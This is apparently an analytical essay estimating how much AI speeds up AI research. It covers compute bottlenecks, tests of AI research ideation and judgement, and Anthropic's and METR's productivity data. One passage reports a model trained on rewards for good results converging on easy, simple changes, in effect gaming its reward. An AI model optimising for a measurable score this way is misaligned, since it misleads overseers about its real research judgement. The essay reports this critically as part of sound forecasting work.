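These figures show that companies consider experiments worth a lot of money, but they don't measure how much one more experiment would add. Budgets are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's projected research and development compute spending for 2025 was about $9 billion. Compute could still be scarce as budgets grow, because an experiment close to the size of the newest model costs more each time models grow.

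### When researchers have to wait for chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the argument that compute will limit progress, then gives reasons to doubt it. According to the argument, machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. They can use their chips more carefully, but only up to a point. After that, additional researchers make no difference, and progress slows as improvements become harder to find.

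The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and compute. Greenblatt's rule assumes that σ is 1. If σ is lower, fixed compute caps the speed of research. With equal weights on labour and compute, the cap is twice the current speed if σ is 0.5, about 5 times if σ is 0.7 and about 30 times if σ is 0.83. Estimates of σ from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

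Forethought's note argues that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 in AI research. Many of the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. A washing machine factory also has no equivalent of testing an idea at a smaller scale. It also argues that a maximum below 10 is implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. These are good reasons not to rely on the economic estimates, but they don't establish a particular value of σ for AI research.

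The maximum speed doesn't matter much at first because the reading tool is such a small improvement. The maximum speed matters more once fast coding has raised researcher uplift to about 2.7. The next table gives the tool's effect on algorithmic progress, assuming labour's weight was 0.55 before coding became fast.

| σ between labour and compute | Added by the reading tool when coding is slow | Added when coding is already 23 times faster |
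|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | less than 0.1% |

Once coding is fast, a reading tool adds more to the researcher's own output, but she also waits for chips more often. If σ is 0.5, the added waiting outweighs the gain, and the tool helps the laboratory slightly less than it did when coding was slow. Whether reading tools become more useful as coding speeds up therefore depends on how well labour can replace compute, unless the tools also improve researchers' choices.

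### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's staff numbers, wages, compute prices and research compute, and asked how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff:

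ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / compute price)

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to compute prices. If σ is above 1, companies can readily replace labour with compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

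Their other version allows for experiments becoming more expensive as models grow. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x · research compute / training compute

The factor x represents how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment with a thousandth of the full training compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, adding labour achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also increases.

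The results conflict because one version uses the price of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, the growing share suggests that companies were using it to replace other things, which points to substitutes. If experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies couldn't do without them, which points to complements. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the newest models, and the data can't settle that.

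The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't have data on each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio varied. The assumption is especially damaging for the version with near-frontier experiments, because it makes the number of those experiments constant. That version explains 98% of the variation in the data, partly because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

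Whitfill and Wu report that their results are qualitatively similar when they change the sample or the way they measure inputs, but their estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The lower estimate is below 1, so it points weakly towards complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Neither number measures how much a reading tool can achieve with fixed compute, particularly since the model treats all labour as equally skilled.

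### Experiments that could settle it

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as a current one but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less algorithmic progress should also expect a laboratory with more and faster researchers to make more. This is a reasonable argument against a σ of 0 in general. But a laboratory could lose a lot by having too few people to use its chips and still gain little from having more people than its chips can support.

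Ho and Whitfill would rather test the question directly, by giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. They also propose testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most carry over, compute is less of a bottleneck. The obstacle is cost, since testing a method at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size.

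Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, perhaps with AI agents replacing some of the human labour. Their cheapest option is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the product of the first two answers is less than the third, the managers consider labour and compute complements, with σ below 1. For example, answers of 1.3 times as much progress from doubling either input and twice as much from doubling both would meet this condition, because 1.3 × 1.3 is 1.69, which is less than 2.

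Researchers could use any of these designs to measure better selection only if they also varied who gets the reading or ideation tool. They could then compare the value of results from teams with equal compute, though the earlier calculation suggests this would take thousands of experiments.

### Getting more from the same chips

Replies to the compute argument usually list ways to learn more from a fixed number of chips. Some of these methods depend much more on reading and judgement than others do.

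If researchers could learn as much from experiments half the size, the laboratory could run 200 a month instead of 100. Forethought's note points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that compute was growing rapidly at the same time, so some gains attributed to better software may have depended on more compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to find and validate.

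A reading tool could help researchers run smaller experiments by comparing many past results and working out which effects survive at larger scales. It would need results for the same methods at several sizes, and much of that evidence is probably inside the major companies, so summarising public papers faster wouldn't be enough. Ho and Whitfill mention that ideas from outside these companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the companies' scale.

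Avoiding wasted runs leaves more compute for useful experiments. Denain and Wu note that research workloads use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, partly because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a tenth of the laboratory's experiment compute goes to avoidable failures, preventing them all would be equivalent to having about 11% more compute. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make progress about 5% faster, roughly as much as the reading tool achieves by saving time. But preventing failures is mostly engineering work. A reading tool would help mainly before a run starts, by spotting that the planned comparison can't answer the researchers' question or that similar settings caused an earlier run to fail. Stopping a bad run early requires a system that can interpret partial results and tell a slow start from a real failure.

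The most direct use for a reading tool is finding existing results so that researchers don't repeat experiments. If 5 of the 100 monthly experiments repeat known failures, replacing them with experiments as good as the other 95 raises successes from 10 to about 10.5. To reach 12 this way, about one experiment in six would have to repeat a known failure. That seems high for a well-run laboratory, though it might be realistic for teams that rarely share negative results.

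Companies behind the frontier may gain more from faster reading, since others have already done many of the experiments they need. Denain and Wu suggest that these companies can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, and so spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. A company at the frontier is more likely to find useful results in its own records, provided they were written down.

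The tool must also assess whether an old result still applies. A data filter that failed on a small model three years ago might work on a larger one today. If researchers learn from the tool that someone has already tried their idea, and drop it without checking the scale, data and training method, they could lose one of the 10 experiments that would have succeeded. To prevent this, the tool would have to show how the old experiment differed from the planned one, which requires a much closer reading than summarizing its conclusion does.

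## How good is AI at reading, ideas and research judgement when tested?

A laboratory that is short of chips gains most from AI that picks better experiments. In most tests of this skill, experts judge an AI's ideas, or researchers check whether the AI agrees with experts about which proposals are good. In a few, researchers carry out the ideas and look at the results. The results matter more than the opinions, because experts are poor at predicting which ideas will work.

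### Ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (AI that works with text) to each propose a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics by searching for relevant papers, generating 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranking them. A language model then rewrote both sets of ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from AI.

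Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 on a scale of 1 to 10, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The researchers' ideas were probably not their best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the AI's 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, so a laboratory that asks such a system for more ideas will soon get repeats.

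In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote it up as a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
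|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, as predicted before the work | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall, before | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. But the final difference between the two groups isn't significant when each idea counts once, so the study is better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas than that those ideas were worse than the human ones. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. The researchers also replaced human raters with cheaper automatic scoring in six of the AI's proposed studies, but leaving those six out doesn't change the result.

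All of these ideas were about prompting, which needs little computing power, and they may be weak evidence about ideas for training better models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models.

### What newer models propose

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six newer models a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and asked them for research proposals in four areas of AI. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. On average, the proposals overlapped with the new papers 26% as much as the new papers overlapped with one another in the literature they cited, and 18% as much in their ideas.

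An idea can be good without matching a human one. Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, matched the most human ideas but received the worst reviews. So the more useful part of the study is a blind review in which 11 experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the new papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 58 for presentation against the papers' 63, and 50 for expected success against 71. The proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to the papers in overall rating, at 47 against 49, and scored slightly higher on soundness, but still trailed on expected success. Those figures cover only 16 of its proposals.

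The comparison probably favours the papers, because they were written after the experiments were done and ideas that fail seldom become papers. Reviewers also labelled the proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, which may have affected the scores they gave. None of the six models was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

According to Zhong and colleagues, AI's main weakness is turning a problem into a method. One of their examples involves a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each word and loses time loading the parts it needs. The human researchers retrained the component that chooses among those parts so that it would reuse recent ones. In one proposal, an AI left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts to load next. In a second proposal, the same AI came up with the human researchers' approach. On the topic of automated research,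 DeepSeek-V4-Flash could cover nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the ways people combined them.

These results may depend partly on how people set the model up. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make over 6,000 blind comparisons between ideas from different AI systems. The study included no human ideas, so it can't show whether AI matches people, but it did test DeepSeek V3.2 both alone and inside five automated workflows. One workflow raised the model's rating by 177 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to win about 73% of comparisons against the model alone, counting ties as half a win. The other four lowered its rating. A laboratory's own research tool could therefore do noticeably better or worse than tests of the underlying model suggest.

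### Can AI tell which of two ideas will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could pick the better of two research ideas. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea.

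Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which seems slightly too harsh. They gave each model every pair twice, in both orders, and marked the answer wrong if the model's choice changed with the order. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. A model that scored 51% but changed its choice on some pairs must have been right on more than 51% of the others.

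Experts found the task very hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The votes were right 49% of the time, compared with 64% for the trained system. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' accuracy to 60%.

In whole pairs, these scores are 22, 29 and 27 out of 45, so the system beat the best experts by two pairs. Those experts also had an unfair advantage, since Wen and colleagues identified them by their answers to the same questions. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, though, and a researcher about to commit a month to one of the ideas would think for much longer. The most convincing result may be that the system was right 64% of the time on 35 ideas whose results nobody had published, so it can't have remembered the answers.

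General-purpose models from 2026 haven't clearly caught up with that specially trained system, although the available test uses a different standard. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two other leading models, scored close to chance.

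The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's score could be due to chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the same 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Researchers make that kind of choice when they pick an experiment, so this would be a bad sign, but 18 pairs are far too few to rely on.

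A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used little text to reason and no web search. A deeper problem is using researchers' preferences as the standard. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study were no better than chance at predicting results, so a model could disagree with researchers and still be right. The preferences also haven't been checked against results, because nobody has carried out these safety proposals.

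Several tests suggest that AI is weak at spotting ideas that sound good but won't work. Chen and colleagues also used 14 models as judges, and the best agreed with experts on 73% of comparisons of overall quality. The gap between models and experts was clearest on feasibility. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals that conference reviewers had scored for soundness. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models in that test rated unsound ideas as sound. People made a similar mistake when they reviewed the AI's prompting ideas in advance.

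### What reading adds to judgement

Wen and colleagues' experiment also shows how much a model gains from reading before it judges. They tried three versions of GPT-4.1, without the special training, on 600 pairs:

| What the model read before choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% |
| Abstracts of related papers | 39% |
| Summaries of the whole papers, written for the question | 53% |

Abstracts didn't help, and Wen and colleagues found that they pushed the model towards older ideas. Whole papers raised the score by 11 points. This makes sense, because abstracts tend to leave out the detailed comparisons that show when a method fails. The difference is also a reason for caution about *Ideation Arena*, where every system saw only titles and abstracts.

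When Zhong and colleagues gave each AI agent a topic, four of the six models cited a wider range of papers than the human researchers did, up to three times as wide. Their ideas still overlapped with one another more than human ideas did. So finding a broad selection of papers seems to be easier for the models than using them to reach a specific plan.

None of these experiments shows how accurately an AI summarises a paper, how often it misses an important one, or how much time it saves a researcher. A model can cite a paper it has misunderstood. The threefold speed-up from the reading tool therefore remains an assumption.

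### The next step in a research session

*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, tested how well models could predict how quickly papers collect citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. It also separates strategic taste, which means choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which means choosing how to do the work. Researchers make tactical choices many times a day, and companies have records of them.

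Anthropic tested such choices on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that moment and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model, which was told how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

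Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The difference is about 17 of the 129 moments. Since every model was tested on the same moments, this is reasonable evidence that the newer model gives better advice in such situations.

This result is much weaker evidence that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. The company acknowledges this and reports in a footnote that when it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

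Suppose for simplicity that every decision is either a detour like those in the first test or a strong step like those in the second, and that the best model wins 64% of the former and 20% of the latter. If d is the fraction of decisions that are detours, then

share of all decisions on which the model's suggestion wins = 0.20 + 0.44 · d

The model wins more than half the time only if detours make up more than 68% of a researcher's decisions. If they make up 20%, it wins about 29% of the time. A researcher who always followed its advice would probably do worse than before.

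A researcher doesn't have to follow the model's advice every time, but to benefit from it she would have to recognise when its suggestion was better than her own plan. The test doesn't measure how often people can do that. Anthropic found the detours by looking back at finished sessions. A researcher about to take a detour doesn't know it, so she can't ask for advice only at those points, where it would help her.

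The judging raises two further doubts. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody tried the AI's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. The judge was also a Claude model and may prefer reasoning that resembles its own. The 20% result is evidence against a strong bias, because a judge that favoured Claude would have done so at the good moments too.

Anthropic's staff describe people's remaining advantage as seeing the bigger picture, whereas Zhong and colleagues found in *IdeaTaste* that models handle broad directions better than concrete methods. Differences between the tasks help reconcile these findings. Anthropic's models could read error messages and partial results from the session, which make a good next step easier to find, while the models in *IdeaTaste* had to invent a method from papers alone. A model can also match the topics that people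 work on without knowing which topic a laboratory should devote its chips to.

### When AI runs the whole project

An AI that can test its own ideas needs less judgement in advance. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a model proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and uses the results to propose more. They gave it two problems: improving a method for teaching a small model mathematics, and training a small language model to a set standard in less time.

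| Problem | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a student on a Stanford course, and the AI's lead of 0.6 points means little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the AI score by finding a simpler training method and then tuning its settings, and that score was the best of about 500 attempts. The human result for training time is the top entry on a public leaderboard, and the AI's result was far worse.

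The AI's first ideas on the second problem were not very good. Prediction error, the measure used there, started at 3.255, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 lowered it to 3.237. After ten rounds of learning from results, and about 800 ideas, it fell to 3.141. The first batch achieved only about a sixth of the eventual improvement. Some of the rest came from trying more ideas, but a separate comparison with GPT-5 showed that learning from results beat the same number of independent attempts.

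This works when each experiment takes little compute. Each training run in the search took 25 minutes, and a laboratory can't run 800 experiments on models close in size to its largest. Si and colleagues also tried training a model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for good results. Its ideas improved on average, but the best one was no better than before, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. A laboratory that judged such a tool by its success rate could mistake this for better research judgement.

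Anthropic reports a more impressive project from April 2026, in which its agents designed all of their own experiments on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

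But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked a normal week. The project shows that agents can work out for themselves how to reach a goal they can measure, but much of the judgement a laboratory needs is about choosing what to measure.

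### Numbers for speed

These studies allow a rough estimate of how much time AI could save on forming ideas. The researchers in the 2024 study took an average of 5.5 hours to write a proposal, and reviewers took about 32 minutes to assess one. If a researcher instead read three AI proposals and kept the best, she would need about 1.6 hours, a task speed-up of about 3.5. That is close to the threefold speed-up in the earlier examples, but it assumes that one proposal in three is as good as her own.

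The time saved is small compared with the 103 hours it took to carry out an idea. It shortens the whole project from 108.5 hours to about 104.6, or by less than 4%. If the AI's ideas were even 4% less likely to succeed, for instance with a 9.6% chance instead of 10%, the time saved per success would disappear.

This changes once coding takes little time. If agents cut the 103 hours to 10, the project shrinks from 15.5 hours to 11.6. The AI's ideas could then be up to about a quarter less likely to succeed without the researcher losing time overall, but each success would use more time on the laboratory's chips.

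The evidence doesn't support any particular speed-up for reading. A factor of 3 is a reasonable illustration, but modellers should try values from about 1, where checking uses up all the time saved, to perhaps 5. They should give almost no credit for a longer list of ideas at a leading company. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and initiatives than it has the capacity to pursue.

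### Numbers for selection

The tests with pairs of ideas are more useful here, because their scores convert into the correlation r between a laboratory's ratings and the true quality of its ideas. If both follow a normal distribution and the pairs are random, then

share of pairs judged correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. Wen and colleagues' results then give the following values:

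| Who chose | Test | Correct | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts voting | 45 pairs | 49% | about 0 |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 pairs | 60% | 0.31 |
| Trained system | 45 pairs | 64% | 0.44 |
| Trained system | 35 unpublished ideas | 64% | 0.41 |
| Trained system | 1,585 pairs | 77% | 0.75 |

The laboratory described earlier has 200 ideas, can run 100 experiments and would get 10 successes by choosing at random. It would get about 14.3 successes with the best experts' r of 0.31, and about 16 with the trained system's r of 0.44. Using the trained system would therefore give about 12% more successes if the laboratory's researchers already judge as well as the best experts, and 60% more if they choose no better than chance.

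The first case is probably closer to the situation at a leading company, where researchers know their own projects and can discuss them. The gain could easily be smaller or larger. With only 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%, so r could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. The pairs also come from published papers, and a company's untested ideas may be harder to judge. But researchers could combine the system's ratings with their own judgement, which might work better than either alone.

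A cautious modeller could therefore multiply research progress by 1.0 for a general-purpose model that gives advice on experiments, and by about 1.1 for a system trained on the results of past experiments. These are rough judgements, and the data are also consistent with 1.3.

A large laboratory could replace the guess with its own data. It has records of thousands of experiments, including unpublished failures. It could train a system on the older experiments and test it on the newer ones. It could also record which experiments AI proposed and how they turned out. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish a related figure, the share of technical advances that AI produced.

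## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own researchers use AI. Most are about code, which is easy to count, whereas few people record how long they spent reading or where an idea came from. The companies also choose what to release, and Toner and colleagues call these voluntary releases patchy. The published figures are strong evidence that AI has made engineering faster at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they include little about its effect on reading, synthesis or ideas.

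### Eight times as much code

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's codebase per person per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

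Both figures measure engineering. Better thinking might even lower them, since a researcher who learns from a paper that her experiment is pointless won't write code for it. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

In another test, Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude has to come up with its own ways to speed up the code, but Anthropic sets the goal, and Claude can time each attempt immediately. A researcher choosing between two training methods often has neither a set goal nor such quick feedback.

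In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The question covered all of their output, so the answers don't separate coding from other work.

A month later, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Kwa quotes its statement that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. According to the card, the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This description distinguishes coding from thinking more clearly than any of Anthropic's numbers do, but the company hasn't published how it estimated overall progress.

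Output could quadruple while progress less than doubles if experiment compute limits progress strongly enough. But by Greenblatt's rule, progress doubles once researcher uplift reaches about 3.5, so an uplift of 4 would more than double it. The employees probably overestimated, and Anthropic also thinks the true figure in March was somewhat lower than 4.

### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa gets the uplift of 2.8 mentioned earlier from the amount of code instead of from people's impressions. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that they still do as much other work as before, and that σ between the two is 1. Then

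researcher uplift = (code output)^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

By Greenblatt's rule, this makes AI R&D as a whole 1.77 times as fast. Kwa notes that the modelling assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

The uplift estimate depends heavily on the share of time that coding took. Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 2.3 if the true share was 40% and 3.5 if it was 60%.

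The figure of 2.83 assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI also makes all other work 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises to

8^0.5 × 1.3^0.5 ≈ 3.22

and R&D as a whole becomes about 1.9 times as fast. Kwa chose 1.3 as an example and didn't measure it. A tool that tripled reading speed and did nothing else would have a similar effect, since it would raise uplift to 3.16 if reading took 10% of researchers' time. So even a perfect measurement of total uplift wouldn't show whether the extra help came from faster reading, better ideas or shorter meetings.

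Kwa discounts self-reports, but he takes the employees' median answer of 4 as a sign that AI helps with more than code. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic ran the poll, employees were merging 5.8 times as much code as before AI, which corresponds to an uplift of 2.4. For the answer of 4 to be literally correct, AI would also have to make all of their non-coding work about 2.8 times faster. That is hard to reconcile with the system card, which came out within weeks of the poll.

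### Why the amount of code narrows the estimate

If Anthropic had reported only that its researchers write code eight times faster, their uplift would depend heavily on σ. It would be 2.2 if σ is 0.5 and 4.5 if σ is 2.

The amount of code is more informative because it also reflects how much time people spend coding after AI makes it faster. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code. Kwa finds that these effects almost cancel out:

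| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ were 0, researchers would not produce eight times as much code. Even instant coding would only let them double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

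The close agreement is partly luck, because the estimate depends least on σ when code output is about 7.4 (e²) times its old level, and 8 is close to that.

A company could use the same method for reading if it knew how many papers its researchers read before and after they had AI. But it would have to decide whether reading an AI's summary counts as reading the paper, and that choice could change the result severalfold.

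### Is the extra code worth as much?

All of these estimates treat a line of code written today as equal to one written before AI. Kwa considers several reasons why a line written today might be worth less.

When Kwa accounts for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of researchers' coding time went to low-stakes code.

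AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is Kwa's rough central figure, the real increase in code is 4.4 times. Also separating low-stakes from high-stakes code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

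Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. Discounting the figure by about half would still be reasonable, but this is a good reason not to discount it by much more.

Some of the new code may matter little to research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they may have done little to improve the next model.

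Researchers may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. If they spend 60% of their week coding when 50% would be best, they have a fifth less time for everything else.

The next table applies some of these discounts to Kwa's simplest model. The assumption that half of the code is worth a tenth as much is invented, though Kwa suggests a value between 5% and 20% for barely useful code.

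| Assumption about the eightfold increase in code | Researcher uplift | Speed of R&D as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is as good as before | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Researchers spend 60% of their time coding instead of 50% | 2.53 | 1.67 |
| Code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Half of the code is worth a tenth as much | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| Code is too long and half of it is worth a tenth as much | 1.55 | 1.27 |

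Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. He thinks the uplift could be below 2 only if at least one of these problems had a very large effect. Going by the last row, two medium-sized effects would be enough, though they may overlap, since the unnecessary lines may be in the programs that nobody needed. A range from 1.5 to 3 seems safer than a minimum of 2. An uplift in that range would make R&D as a whole 1.25 to 1.8 times as fast, and the lower two thirds of those speeds fit well with Anthropic's statement that the speedup was well short of a doubling.

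### How well do people judge their own speed?

The main reason to distrust self-reports is the result of the same METR trial, in which the 16 developers thought AI made them about 20% faster when it actually made them about 20% slower. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for and timed each task.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have improved greatly. METR tried to measure the effect again, but by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. More developers than before also said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so METR thinks its new estimate is probably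 a lower bound on the speedup.

The old trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Help with reading may be even harder to judge, because code eventually runs or fails, but a researcher who reads a summary may never find out what it left out.

METR (2026) also estimated how much time AI saved seven of its own technical staff, using transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and these figures are soft upper bounds on the real gains.

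From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times faster. When METR asked in three different ways how AI changed the value of respondents' work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

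Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed, on two or more questions, that their work was at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

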